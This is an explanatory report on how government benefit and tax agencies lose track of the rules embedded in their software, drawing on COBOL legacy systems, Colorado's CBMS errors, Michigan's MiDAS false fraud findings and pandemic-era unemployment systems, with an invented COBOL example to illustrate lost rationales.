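# How governments lost track of the rules in their own software, and what that predicts for AI

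## How law becomes program code in benefit and tax agencies

Legislatures set the rules for benefits and taxes, and agencies apply them to everyone who files a claim or a return. Since the 1960s and 1970s, agencies have used computer programs to do much of the arithmetic and a good deal of the deciding. Each of these rules therefore exists both as legal text and as program code, and the two can differ. If the people who wrote the code have retired and nobody kept their notes, an agency may go on applying a rule that none of its staff can state. Something similar could happen where an AI model decides cases, and the older software is the nearest precedent for judging how likely that is. Two well-documented American examples are unemployment insurance, which the states run, and the individual income tax, which the federal Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects.

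Unemployment insurance, created under the Social Security Act of 1935, replaces part of a lost wage for a limited number of weeks for people who lose a job through no fault of their own. *Information Technology* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes how the federal government and the states divide control. Federal law sets the broad categories of workers covered, a federal tax, and the data that states must report. Each state decides who is eligible, how much they receive and what its employers pay. The federal Department of Labor oversees the states but does not run their programs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2023), a federal payroll tax of at most $42 per worker per year pays mainly for administration, and state payroll taxes pay for almost all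 regular benefits. The 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands each have a program, and programmers must turn the benefit formula of each of these 53 programs into code.

A tax agency's central record is its master file, which holds a running account for every taxpayer. According to a 2006 IRS manual, the master files are the "official control records," and each account is identified by a taxpayer number, which for most individuals is the Social Security number. Every action on an account carries a three-digit code, and together these codes form the account's history. Code 020, for example, closes or deactivates an account, according to the IRS's *Transaction Codes Pocket Guide* (2012). The system for individual taxpayers, the Individual Master File, dates from the 1960s, and in 2023 GAO still called it the authoritative source for individual tax accounts.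 It also helps the IRS assess tax and generate refunds, as the trade site MeriTalk reported from a GAO post, so its code has to contain tax rules.

### From statute to workaround

Utah's unemployment law shows how much a programmer has to decide even when the text looks exact. Under the Utah Code's *Benefits and Eligibility*, the weekly benefit is 1/26 of the worker's wages in the best-paid quarter of the base period, minus $5, rounded down to a whole dollar. (A quarter has 13 weeks, so 1/26 of its wages is half the worker's average weekly pay in that quarter. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Monetary Entitlement*, the base period in almost all states is the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters before the claim.) The benefit is capped at 62.5% of the average weekly wage in insured work "during the preceding fiscal year minus $5". This could mean subtracting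 the $5 after taking 62.5% of the average wage, or before, which would lower the cap by only about $3. The programmer has to choose one reading before the program will run, even though lawyers can leave the question open for years.

The legislature also leaves gaps on purpose. The same chapter of the Utah Code lets the department decide by regulation how to treat a person who starts or loses a regular job mid-week, and lets it waive the duty to register for work where compliance "would be oppressive". A regulation can therefore lawfully add rules that no legislator voted on.

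The agency then writes a staff manual so that clerks will handle phrases such as "good faith effort" to find work in the same way. Additions to the law become harder to trace at this stage. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron draws on Evelyn Brodkin's research on front-line welfare offices, where staff make their own policy when the official policy is ambiguous or contradictory. Citron worries that a later program may automate these unofficial policies, although they never went through the public procedure that a regulation requires.

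Programmers then need a specification of the program's inputs, computations and outputs. Exceptions can get lost at this stage. Federal law limits unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions, which refer to still others. Citron argues that a programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. This is conjecture, but a similar omission occurred in Florida. In 2005 the state's online application, the only way to apply, had no menu option for a relative seeking benefits on a child's behalf. The missing option was enough to keep these relatives from applying, though state law entitled them to.

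The difficulty of coding a policy can also change the policy before anyone adopts it. A legal-services worker whom Citron cites recalled that information technology specialists in Massachusetts had talked officials out of benefit policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. A good specification also depends on people who know the program's rules thoroughly, and several of the nine states that GAO examined in 2012 reported that they did not have enough of them.

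Colorado's benefits system is a clear example of errors in the code itself. State programmers entered policy into the system's decision tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the software that ran them. Citron counts more than 900 incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007. Under one, patients with breast or cervical cancer could not get Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, if they exceeded income and asset limits found in neither federal nor state law. The state took two years to fix it. Other errors favored claimants, such as one that gave food stamps to college students who did not work the 20 hours a week that federal law required. The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the new system in 2005 and attributed the incorrect rules partly to programmers misinterpreting policy. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) likewise attributes such errors in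 benefit systems more often to mistake or inattention.

The figure of 900 comes from the state's release notes, which recorded corrections, so it includes only errors that somebody caught. Citron treats Colorado as a worst case, but suggests that less conspicuous errors elsewhere may survive longer because nobody notices them. Colorado's system was new, and its rules departed from the law from the start, so neither age nor forgetting explains the discrepancy.

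Staff had to keep paying claims in the meantime. Eligibility workers in Colorado typed in fictitious data to get round the errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. In an office that works this way, much of the outcome depends on what a clerk knows to type. Older systems collect similar additions. Virginia's managers told GAO that unforeseen changes, including new legislation, had forced them to patch their unemployment system. States in a 2010 survey reported building side systems that did not connect properly with the main one.

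### COBOL, assembly language and the overnight run

Many of these programs are legacy systems, meaning old systems that an agency still depends on and finds hard to change or replace. As of June 2023, 34 of the 53 states and territories still used one for unemployment benefits, taxes or both, according to GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023). Legacy systems typically run on mainframes, the large central computers that were once the only kind of computer.

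Early mainframe programmers commonly wrote in assembly language, in which each line is close to a single machine instruction, such as fetching a number, adding another, or jumping to another place if the result is zero. A benefit formula can take many such lines, none of which looks like a formula. COBOL (Common Business Oriented Language) arrived in 1959 as an attempt at a language for office work that could run on different machines and read somewhat like English. Glenn Fleishman's *It's COBOL all the way down* (Increment, 2018) describes how programmers turned the steps that clerks followed with index cards and punch cards into code without rethinking them. Bill Hinshaw, who started in the early 1960s and later founded a COBOL consulting firm, told Fleishman that programmers had to extract the rules from the organization while still learning its business, which suggests that the specification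 was partly a set of conversations.

COBOL is easier to read line by line than as a whole. In early versions, any part of a program could change any variable, and a GO TO command could send the machine to almost any other part. Someone who finds and fully understands the line that calculates a benefit still cannot be sure that its result is the amount on the check, because another line far away in the same program may change the number first.

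Mainframe systems also do much of their work in batches. The agency gathers claims, payments and corrections into a file, and a program works through the whole file in one run, often overnight. This handles millions of accounts efficiently, but nobody is looking at an individual case when the program applies the rule to it. Under the IRS manual (*Part 2. Information Technology*), processing centers should send their master-file input to a computing center in Martinsburg every day. In 2006, the IRS updated most of the master files weekly. Since January 2012, IRS date codes have marked whether an account's activity belongs to a particular day of the week or to weekly processing only.

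Agencies kept their old COBOL systems partly because they worked. Increment reports that COBOL programs had handled huge volumes reliably for so long that the cost of moving outweighed the benefit. Chris Livesey of Micro Focus, which sells COBOL tools and so has an interest in customers keeping COBOL, said the best outcome of an expensive rewrite was "back to square one". Ohio took roughly ten years, from planning to deployment, and about $88 million to replace its unemployment benefits system. All nine states in GAO's 2012 review named limited funding or rising system costs as a major challenge, and six had trouble staffing an old system and its replacement at the same time.

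The IRS suspended work essential to replacing the Individual Master File because it had moved resources to higher priorities. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) reports that the agency also paused its modernization programs in March 2025 to reconsider them. In the design that the IRS (2023) describes, even CADE 2, the newer database for taxpayer accounts, relies on existing master-file programs. In July 2025 GAO listed 11 federal systems as most in need of modernization. Both Treasury systems on the list run on COBOL and assembly language, which fewer and fewer people have the skills to support.

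### An invented example: $350 or $338

The following state and its program are invented, but the formula is ordinary. Florida, Idaho, Mississippi and South Dakota all pay 1/26 of the highest quarter's wages, within each state's own limits, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws Effective January 2026* (2026).

Suppose the law sets the weekly benefit at the claimant's highest quarter's wages divided by 26, with a floor of $100 and a cap of $500. A claimant who earned $9,100 in her best quarter should receive 9,100 ÷ 26 = $350 a week. The agency's program contains these lines, in simplified COBOL:

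```
000100  COMPUTE WEEKLY-BENEFIT = HIGH-QTR-WAGES / 26.
000200  IF WEEKLY-BENEFIT < 100 MOVE 100 TO WEEKLY-BENEFIT.
000300  IF WEEKLY-BENEFIT > 500 MOVE 500 TO WEEKLY-BENEFIT.
000400  IF EMPLOYER-CLASS = 7 SUBTRACT 12 FROM WEEKLY-BENEFIT.
000500  MOVE WEEKLY-BENEFIT TO PAYMENT-AMOUNT.
```

Line 100 divides the claimant's wages in their best quarter, here $9,100, by 26 and stores the result, 350. Line 200 raises any result below 100 to 100, the floor, and line 300 lowers any result above the cap to the cap. Line 400 subtracts $12 if the employer class, a number the agency assigns to each employer, is 7. Line 500 copies the result to the field from which the agency pays. Most claimants with these wages get $350, but those whose employer is in class 7 get $338. Programmers can add a comment to a line, a note for human readers that the machine skips, but nobody added one to line 400.

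The order of the lines also matters. Because the deduction comes after the floor, a class 7 claimant with $2,600 in her best quarter gets $88, less than the legal minimum. One with $13,000 gets $500 before the deduction and $488 after it. If the programmer had put the deduction before the floor and the cap, the first claimant would get $100. Someone with $15,600 would lose nothing to the deduction, because it would reduce her benefit from $600 to $588, still above the $500 cap.

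The **authorised rule** is the rule that statute, regulation or official policy tells the agency to apply. In the example, the law sets the benefit at min(500, max(100, *W*/26)), where *W* is the highest quarter's wages, which comes to $350 for the claimant with $9,100. The **operative rule** is the rule that the system applies to cases, whether or not anyone authorised it. Here it is the same formula, less $12 for employer class 7. The **rationale** is the reason a rule was adopted and the authority for it, neither of which the program contains for line 400.

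It would be risky to delete the $12 as a bug, because real unemployment law is full of provisions that look just as odd. Connecticut pays most workers 1/26 of the average of their two highest quarters, but it pays construction workers 1/26 of the single highest. With quarters of $9,100 and $6,500, and leaving aside any allowance for dependents, that is $300 for most people and $350 for a construction worker. Pennsylvania adds $2 to 4% of the highest quarter's wages and multiplies the sum by 0.98. The invented legislature might once have ordered a deduction for one industry and later repealed it, without anyone changing the program. A director might have ordered it in a memo, or a programmer might have misread a specification. The line of code would look the same in each case. A clerk who has noticed the problem may enter class 6 for the employer, which produces the lawful $350 but leaves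 a false fact in the file.

Utah's $5 deduction is better documented. The 2006 text of the Utah Code's *Benefits* section sets the benefit at 1/26, with no deduction. The current text subtracts $5 for benefit years that begin after payments under a section of the 2009 federal stimulus act have ended. A programmer who found SUBTRACT 5 in Utah's system could therefore confirm the legal authority for it and work out roughly when it was introduced, but neither text gives the reason for choosing $5.

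## What it means for an agency to lose a rule

The agency in the invented example could find the $12 deduction by reading line 400 of a file, but it could not explain it. When people say that "nobody knows the rules" in an old system, they may mean that nobody can find the rules or that nobody can explain them. Depending on which they mean, fixing the problem could take an afternoon or be impossible on any budget.

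In this report, an agency has lost a rule when it still applies the rule but nobody there can state it in time for an appeal, a court deadline or a new law. The definition includes a time limit because somebody could usually work out the rule eventually. An agency that can still state a rule but no longer knows the reason for it has not lost the rule.

### Five conditions under one complaint

An agency may be said to have lost a rule in at least five situations. The code may be readable, but nobody has read it. There may be only a few people who know how to read it. The code may be clear, but the reasons behind it are lost. The source code may be missing, leaving only the running program. Or the program may be gone too, leaving only past decisions.

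Unread code is the mildest case. A COBOL programmer who knows which program calculates the benefit would find SUBTRACT 12 within hours. On a real system, finding the right program and checking that no other one changes the amount could take weeks. The work is ordinary, but claimants can seldom pay for it, and Citron explains why. American courts decide how much of a hearing a person is owed by weighing what that person stands to lose, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, against the government's costs. An expert who deciphers the code costs the same whether the answer helps one claimant or ten thousand, but courts consider one claimant at a time. Someone in employer class 7 who draws benefits for 26 weeks loses 26 × $12 = $312, which would not pay for a day of the expert's time, although a thousand such claimants lose $312,000 between them.

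Outsiders may also lack permission to read the code. Texas's health and human services agency refused a public-records request for the data model of its benefits system, TIERS, arguing that source code was not public information. The state attorney general agreed in 2004, reasoning that releasing it would expose confidential client information. Citron objects that the part of the code containing the rules holds no client data.

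When only a few people can read the code, an agency can still search it for a rule, but it may struggle to find someone to do the search. Fortune (2019) reported that the federal Department of Transportation's 48-year-old system for reports of hazardous-materials incidents had become difficult to maintain because very few workers knew the older applications. Government auditors have found eight federal systems that use old programming languages, according to FedScoop. If the $12 deduction were in assembly language, the agency might wait months for a contractor and pay a premium. It would still get its answer, and it could train someone to find the next one. The shortage becomes dangerous when the agency needs an answer before a contractor is available.

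Line 400 is a case where the text is clear but the rationale is gone. Rereading the line or hiring a better programmer won't recover the rationale. The agency has to look outside the program, in old session laws, memos and court orders, and ask retired staff what they remember. The search may take a day if somebody kept the memo, or it may fail.

An agency that has lost a program's source code can usually still work out what rules the program applies. Programmers write source code, and another program translates it into instructions for the machine. The machine runs only the translated version, so an agency can keep using a program for years after losing the version people can read. Specialists can turn the machine's instructions back into something like assembly language, though without comments and often without meaningful names, so that EMPLOYER-CLASS becomes a numbered place in memory.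 Staff can also run test cases. If two invented claimants each earned $9,100 and differed only in employer class, they would get $350 and $338, which would reveal the deduction.

Testing gets harder when a rule depends on several facts at once. If the program subtracted the $12 only for class 7 employers in one county, a tester who changed one field at a time might never see it. Trying every combination is easy for two or three fields, but a dozen fields with ten possible values each give a trillion combinations. Testers therefore need some idea of where to look, and they can rarely be certain they have found every rule.

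There seems to be no well-documented case of a named government agency losing all the source code of a system it was still running. Such cases may exist, since agencies have little reason to publicize them. The closest accounts come from CGI, a contractor that sells AI-assisted recovery of old code and so benefits if the problem looks serious. In one, an unnamed agency took over an application from the outside body that had built it, with roughly 20% of the source code redacted and almost no documentation. In another, a federal financial system lost its contractor to budget cuts, leaving the agency with heavily redacted, undocumented source code. The two accounts may describe the same system. In both, the agency had at least some of the source code, and whoever redacted the rest presumably still had the original.

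The last condition begins when an agency switches a system off without keeping a usable copy of the program. (The Department of Transportation shut down its hazardous-materials system in May 2019, though nothing suggests it threw the program away.) An analyst can still learn a good deal from past decisions. If the invented agency kept each claimant's wages, employer class and payment, an analyst could sort the file and see that class 7 claimants got $12 less, and in which month that started. The order of the program's lines is harder to establish because it affects the payment only in unusual cases, such as a class 7 claimant at the cap who got $488 instead of $500. If no such person ever claimed, two versions of the rule fit the record equally well.

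All this assumes that the agency stored the facts along with the results. Without those facts, an archive would show some claimants at $350 and others at $338, with nothing to distinguish them. Citron reports that the designers of TIERS and of Colorado's benefits system chose not to include audit trails, which record the facts and rules behind each decision. Texas's inspector general concluded that nobody could determine what information the system had used to set a person's benefits. Colorado's system could not even list the people it had found ineligible.

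### What is gone for good

An operative rule is strictly unrecoverable only if the source code is gone, no copy of the program will run, and the surviving decisions fit more than one version of the rule. This should be rare for a system in use, because an agency still paying people by a rule has a program that applies it. Losses will tend to involve retired systems and unusual cases. A rule may also vanish without trace if the situation it covered never arose, in which case it never affected anyone.

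The rationale for a rule can't be worked out from the system itself, because line 400 and the payments would look the same whatever the reason behind them. Only outside evidence can show why the rule was written, and none is left once the papers have been shredded and the people have died. Probably nobody has counted how often this happens. But programmers seldom wrote reasons into code, and agencies were under no pressure to record them elsewhere, so many rationales are probably gone for good.

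An agency that has lost the reason for a rule can still change it, but it is guessing about what else will break. It does not need to know why someone introduced the $12 deduction in 1983 to see that today's statute does not contain it. It can remove the line, or ask the legislature to authorise the deduction. But the authority for a rule may lie somewhere other than the statute book. In a settlement described by NCLEJ, a legal advocacy group that represented the claimants, Colorado agreed to stop cutting off health coverage automatically when a worker had not processed a family's renewal forms by the due date. A programmer who later found code holding those cases open might take it for a bug, unless somebody had noted the settlement next to it.

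### How programmers change policy

Agencies lose track of the rules in new systems too, which suggests that old code is not the main cause. Citron's article is largely about agencies that did not know what rules their new systems applied. Her central claim is that programmers change policy when they translate it into code, usually without intending to.

Citron gives several reasons. Computer languages have a smaller vocabulary than human languages and may not capture a policy's nuances. Programmers prefer yes-or-no questions, while many policies require an official to weigh several facts together. Programmers are also rarely experts in the government program they are writing code for, and governments often use the same designers for many different programs because it is cheaper. People who know both programming and policy are hard to find and expensive.

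The changed rule has the effect of a new regulation. It applies to everyone whose case meets it, but no official proposed it, the public had no chance to comment on it, and the head of the agency cannot repeal it without knowing it exists. Citron compares this to the delegations of lawmaking power that the Supreme Court objected to in the 1930s, when Congress gave sweeping powers to the executive. Private contractors who carry out policy, such as hospital doctors interpreting Medicaid rules, tend to know their field, but programmers usually lack that expertise and have no authority to make rules.

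A hypothetical example in the article shows why this is hard to detect from a single case. A sixty-year-old woman in Colorado loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's, and then lives on the street. Federal food stamp rules count her as homeless, which can raise her allotment, and a temporary stay of up to 90 days in someone else's home does not change that. The worker enters the facts, but the system does not classify her as homeless. The cause might be the worker's misreading of the stay with the sister, a coded rule that wrongly excludes people who have stayed with relatives, or the answer to a question on one of the system's real screens about whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar", which had no basis in federal or state policy. Neither the woman nor the worker can tell which. A hearing could correct a worker's mistake, but a wrong rule would affect everyone in her situation.

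Human review did not help much in the systems Citron studied. In Colorado, Texas and California, eligibility workers reviewed the computer's result before issuing the final decision, but large numbers of decisions were still wrong. Citron attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it. She also expects workers who come to see themselves as data processors to stop learning the rules the computer applies. If so, automation itself leaves an agency with fewer people who can state its rules, whatever language the code is in.

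The weak point in Citron's argument is her claim that programmers "inevitably" alter rules. Her evidence comes from systems that failed conspicuously, and she does not count how many rules a typical system gets right. The evidence shows that programmers can change policy on a large scale without anyone in charge noticing, but not how often they do.

### Colorado's new benefits system

The Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) replaced six aging systems on September 1, 2004. *Colorado Benefits Management System (B)* (Fukami and McCubbrey 2006) describes its development. The state signed a fixed-price contract with EDS before anyone had settled what the system was required to do. EDS first proposed adapting code from Arkansas, but instead used code it was writing for California. In its final report in January 2004, the outside monitor, Maximus, warned of a "high volume of defects" in the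 state's decision tables. The state then let Maximus's contract lapse for lack of funds. Four county directors wrote in August that a September launch was unacceptable. Citron adds that the state tried the system in a few counties for only twenty days, and that EDS did not test whether the embedded rules matched policy.

The wrong rules were specific, and most were simple. Besides the cancer patients and students already mentioned, the system violated a federal regulation by denying Medicaid to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". It cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, although Colorado law disqualified someone with a drug conviction only if the court had found misuse of food stamps. It did not accept phone bills as a household expense, although federal rules did. None of these provisions is hard to code. Somebody entered the wrong condition,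 and the state began using the table before anyone had compared it with the law.

People found the errors mostly by running into them. County workers filed help-desk tickets, claimants complained, newspapers reported individual cases, and lawyers sued. In 2005 Deloitte's consultants counted 175 separate defects in the Medicaid rules table alone. Tickets fell from a peak of about 5,200 in March 2005 to about 3,800 in July, which the state took as a sign of progress. But county workers told Fukami and McCubbrey that a ticket could take two hours to prepare and that many of them had stopped filing them. The count of more than 900 incorrect rules is therefore probably low. It also can't be turned into an error rate, because Citron does not say how many rules the tables contained.

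The evidence on the decisions themselves is mixed. Citron cites a food stamp error rate of about 2.9% before the launch and 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. State auditors found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications and 41% of the Medicaid cases they sampled. But these errors were of many kinds, and would include mistyped wages as well as wrong rules.

The best evidence against blaming the coded rules comes from the state's own reviewers. For the Colorado Department of Health Care Policy and Financing's *Medicaid Eligibility Quality Control*, they drew 234 denials and terminations at random from March 2006 to February 2007, in Medicaid and the children's health plan, and looked for the cause of each error:

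| Type of error | Cases | Share of 234 |
|---|---|---|
| System reached the wrong result from the data entered | 1 | 0.4% |
| Worker entered data wrongly | 22 | 9.4% |
| Office missed the processing deadline | 17 | 7.3% |
| Notice to the client late, missing or inaccurate | 37 | 15.8% |

According to these figures, data entry errors caused far more mistakes than wrong rules did. One common error was entering a worker's pay as twice a month when it came every two weeks, which leaves out two paychecks a year.

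The department had an interest in this result, and it had been correcting the tables for a year and a half before the sample began. A single error in 234 cases is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%. In that one case, the system had miscalculated income, and from a further small sample the reviewers concluded that it had probably misapplied a formula for how much income to disregard. Most of the people affected qualified for coverage in some other way, but a few had been refused all help, and the department ordered a full review. A worker's mistake affects one family, but a wrong formula affects every family it is applied to until someone notices, so one such error in a sample can mean many more outside it. The department also needed system changes to correct many of the faulty notices, which indicates that those errors came from the system and not from clerks.

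In court, the state had to answer mainly for delay. Claimants' advocates sued in August 2004, and that December a Denver judge ordered the state to open an emergency call center and clear 30,000 overdue applications. NCLEJ reports that the court approved a settlement on January 3, 2008. The settlement required the state to meet processing deadlines, tell counties to refund money they had collected because of the system's errors, and investigate systemic computer problems that the plaintiffs identified. The judge did not have to rule on the hundreds of incorrect rules individually. *Colorado Benefits Management System (C)* (Fukami and McCubbrey, 2011) reports that Colorado separately lost an appeal over food stamp overpayments and had to repay the federal government $10,864,345. By December 2010 the claimants' lawyers were back in court over delays.

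Colorado had an earlier failure with an older computer. Until 1996, people who lost welfare also lost Medicaid, and the computer ended their Medicaid automatically. Congress then separated the two programs. KFF Health News' *In $18M Settlement, Colorado to Restore Medicaid to Those Wrongly Denied Coverage* describes how the state trained staff to work around its "aged" machine instead of reprogramming it. The workaround failed, more than 40,000 people wrongly lost coverage, and the state agreed to an $18 million settlement. The software's age did harm because it made the rule hard to change, but officials knew exactly which rule the computer was applying and why it was now unlawful.

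### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The agency had come out of the recession owing the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Officials wanted software that would decide as much of each claim as possible without staff, including whether the claimant had committed fraud.

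One of the system's rules, as a federal trial court described it in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, spread a claimant's income for a quarter evenly over every week. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, is laid off, and truthfully reports no income for the other eight. The formula gives $6,500 ÷ 13 = $500 for each week, so the worker appears to have hidden $500 a week for eight weeks.

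According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's later opinion in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the system flagged the discrepancy, generated a questionnaire, and decided the case using "logic trees", which are branching sets of yes-or-no conditions. It then sent a notice of fraud and started collection, which could mean seizing tax refunds and garnishing wages. A person could step in at most stages but did not have to. According to the summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), failing to return the questionnaire or picking certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud.

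If both rules had been written down, a lawyer would have seen that they depart from the law. Benefits depend on what a person earns in a given week, which an average does not show. Michigan's fraud penalties are for people who intentionally mislead the agency, and an unanswered questionnaire is poor evidence of intent, especially if the person never received it. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that lawsuits also allege the system took an employer's word that a worker had quit when the employer had laid the worker off. The state demanded repayment plus a 400% fine and interest.

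Lawyers noticed the false fraud charges before the agency acknowledged them. Steve Gray, who directed a legal-aid project for the unemployed, told Michigan Public (2015) that he was seeing "case after case after case" of honest claimants charged with fraud, and that the rise had started around the time of the new system. One claimant hired an attorney with $2,000 he had saved for his taxes, and the judge found no evidence against him. In 2016 the state's Auditor General reported that only 8% of the fraud findings had been upheld on appeal and that many people had never received notice, according to Michigan Public (2016). The error rate across all fraud findings was probably somewhat lower than the appeals suggest, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

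Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that state reviewers found 93% of the cases they examined to be wrong. That rate is the most quoted number, but it applies only to the cases they examined. According to Government Technology, the agency has acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations from the period when MiDAS decided cases with no human check. If 20,000 is 93% of the cases reviewed, the reviewers had looked at about 21,500. A person had been involved in some 28,000 further findings, which had a lower but still significant error rate.

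Claimants won against the state but not against its officials. In 2019, Michigan's Supreme Court limited the class action to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after March 9, 2015. In July 2022 it held that the plaintiffs could seek damages, and that October the state announced a $20 million settlement (State of Michigan, 2022). The court of claims gave final approval in January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). In the separate federal case, a divided appeals panel sharply criticized the system in June 2023 but held that the agency's leaders should not face a jury (Ferguson, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*, 2023).

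Michigan is a weaker example of a lost rule than Colorado. Officials set out to automate fraud findings, and the logic trees were part of the design, so someone at the agency or its contractors could presumably have stated the rules at any time. The agency kept the details from the public, but that is different from losing them. Its leaders appear not to have known how the rules worked when applied to real people, and they could have learned that early by checking a few hundred findings by hand.

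### Old languages and unrecorded translation

Both systems used languages that people could read. Colorado's own programmers wrote its decision tables. Michigan's logic trees were about as simple as automated decisions get, and the trial court remarked that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The Colorado agency knew the authorised rules, which were in the statute book throughout, but not the operative ones. By the definition above, it had lost the operative rules from the day it started applying them.

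The agency lacked a record of which provision each coded rule was meant to carry out, who decided how to interpret that provision, and who checked the resulting code. Citron's footnotes later supplied part of this record by pairing many of Colorado's corrections with the statute or regulation that the earlier code had violated. If the state had compared its code with the law before launch, it would have found many of the same errors when they were easier to fix.

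Two notorious failures cannot show that new systems are worse than old ones. Colorado's food stamp errors rose when its new system, CBMS, came in, but CBMS and the old systems did different jobs. Nextgov's *A boost for state aid* (2008) notes that CBMS contained software for deciding eligibility and therefore needed more information than the old systems had stored. County workers had presumably done some of the deciding before, and no programmer had ever written down what they knew. Most old systems have also never been audited rule by rule, so they may contain just as many departures from the law, which staff and claimants have come to accept as the rules.

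An unrecorded translation of rules into code becomes more expensive to reconstruct as it ages. In 2005 Colorado could still ask the people who had filled in the tables. Twenty years later it hired independent assessors, who found "spaghetti code" with years of layered quick fixes, in which even small changes were risky, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). The state decided that rebuilding the system, at an estimated $140 million to $190 million, was safer than repairing it. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was already calling MiDAS "antiquated" in December 2023, ten years after it went live (*UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues*, 2023). Both systems went wrong when they were new, and both became legacy systems even though neither was written in COBOL.

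## State unemployment systems in the pandemic

Congress passed the Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security (CARES) Act on March 27, 2020, and every state unemployment agency had to apply it at once. The Act created three main unemployment programs. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) covered self-employed people and others not eligible for ordinary unemployment insurance. Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation (PEUC) gave up to 13 more weeks of benefits to people who had used up their regular benefits. Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation (FPUC) added $600 a week to every recipient's benefit until the end of July. According to the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021), workers filed more than 57 million initial claims between March 28 and August 1, compared with 11 million in all of 2019.

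An agency that had lost track of the rules in its software should have done badly under this pressure, because programmers cannot safely change a program if nobody knows what it does. An agency with too few staff or a weak website would have done badly too, so evidence of lost rules has to be more specific. An example is a change that came late, or paid people the wrong amount, because nobody at the agency could state what the existing code did. Official auditors mostly asked about speed, fraud and outages, so the evidence on lost rules comes from details they recorded while investigating those problems.

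### New Jersey's call for COBOL programmers

In early April 2020, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, publicly asked for volunteer COBOL programmers. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) cites news coverage of the appeal as a sign of trouble in states with COBOL systems. Several of these states needed COBOL programmers when the pandemic began, and there were too few, even though some came out of retirement to help.

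The New Jersey State Auditor later reached a different view of the technology. Its report, *Department of Labor and Workforce Development Unemployment Systems*, which covers July 2019 to May 2022, found no evidence that deficiencies in the department's technology had delayed initial claims or recertifications, the regular filings that keep a claim going.

A new claim in New Jersey starts on a website or phone line, goes to an intermediate system where staff correct anything that needs attention, and then moves to a mainframe system called LOOPS (Local Office Online Payment System). The auditors read the logs from March 1 to May 1, 2020. On the web side, they found 12 incidents that might have stopped people from filing. These lasted 84 minutes on average and took up at most 1.6% of the hours when filing was open. Of about 68,000 program runs on the mainframe in the same period, 121 (0.18%)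 failed. Staff usually fixed these failures within about seven hours, while LOOPS was offline for its overnight run anyway. Eight incidents, affecting 29 programs, took more than a day to fix.

The department was also changing the LOOPS programs much faster than usual:

| Period | Initial claims | Changes to LOOPS programs |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to February 2020 | 332,335 | 30 |
| March to October 2020 | 1,744,339 | 120 |
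| November 2020 to June 2021 | 495,872 | 76 |
| July 2021 to February 2022 | 326,260 | 70 |

The department installed 120 changes in eight months, about one every two days, which it could hardly have done if nobody there understood the code. The auditors examined 35 changes related to pandemic unemployment and found that staff had "backed out" two of them, restoring the earlier version. Staff had skipped testing or approval for both, and neither change directly concerned claims processing. The auditors chose the 35 by judgment rather than at random, so two in 35 is not an error rate for all the changes.

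These figures are good evidence against the idea that no one could understand New Jersey's old system, but weaker evidence that the system played no part in the delays. The auditors checked whether the machines ran, but not whether LOOPS paid people the right amounts. If an old rule sent too many claims to staff for correction, claimants could have kept waiting even though every computer program finished on time each night. The department could not give the federal inspector general data showing how quickly it had paid claims under any of the three new benefit programs.

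The same audit also shows how New Jersey could later lose track of the rules in its software. Department policy required staff to document each change's expected effects, testing and approval, but staff acknowledged that they had no formal documentation of the changes. The auditors found the same gap in changes completed before the pandemic, and the department still was not producing the documents in 2022, when the pace had slowed, so the surge in work does not explain it. The auditors had a list showing the program, the date, who had installed each change and a brief description. For anything more, they relied on comments in the code and long conversations with staff.

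Those conversations were possible because people who remembered the changes still worked there. When the auditors checked the department's emergency operations plan, 15 of the 37 staff members named in it had left state service. If the people behind the 296 changes in the table leave too, some of those changes will keep running every night with nobody able to explain them, like the invented $12 deduction.

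### California's experienced claims staff

On July 29, 2020, California's governor appointed a strike team to examine the state's Employment Development Department. It was led by Yolanda Richardson, the state's secretary of government operations, and Jennifer Pahlka, who founded Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government technology. Their report, *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations* (Richardson and Pahlka 2020), describes a shortage of staff to process claims by hand. In one week of August, the department received about 60,000 electronic claims a day and sent 40% of them, or 24,147 a day, to staff for manual processing. It had never processed more than 2,400 a day by hand. An experienced employee could handle 24 claims a day, so keeping up would have taken about 1,000 such employees doing nothing else. In late September, more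 than 1.6 million claims were unpaid, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overseeing Improvements at EDD During COVID 19* (2020). About 600,000 of these were applications that nobody had processed, and the rest were existing claims that had been interrupted.

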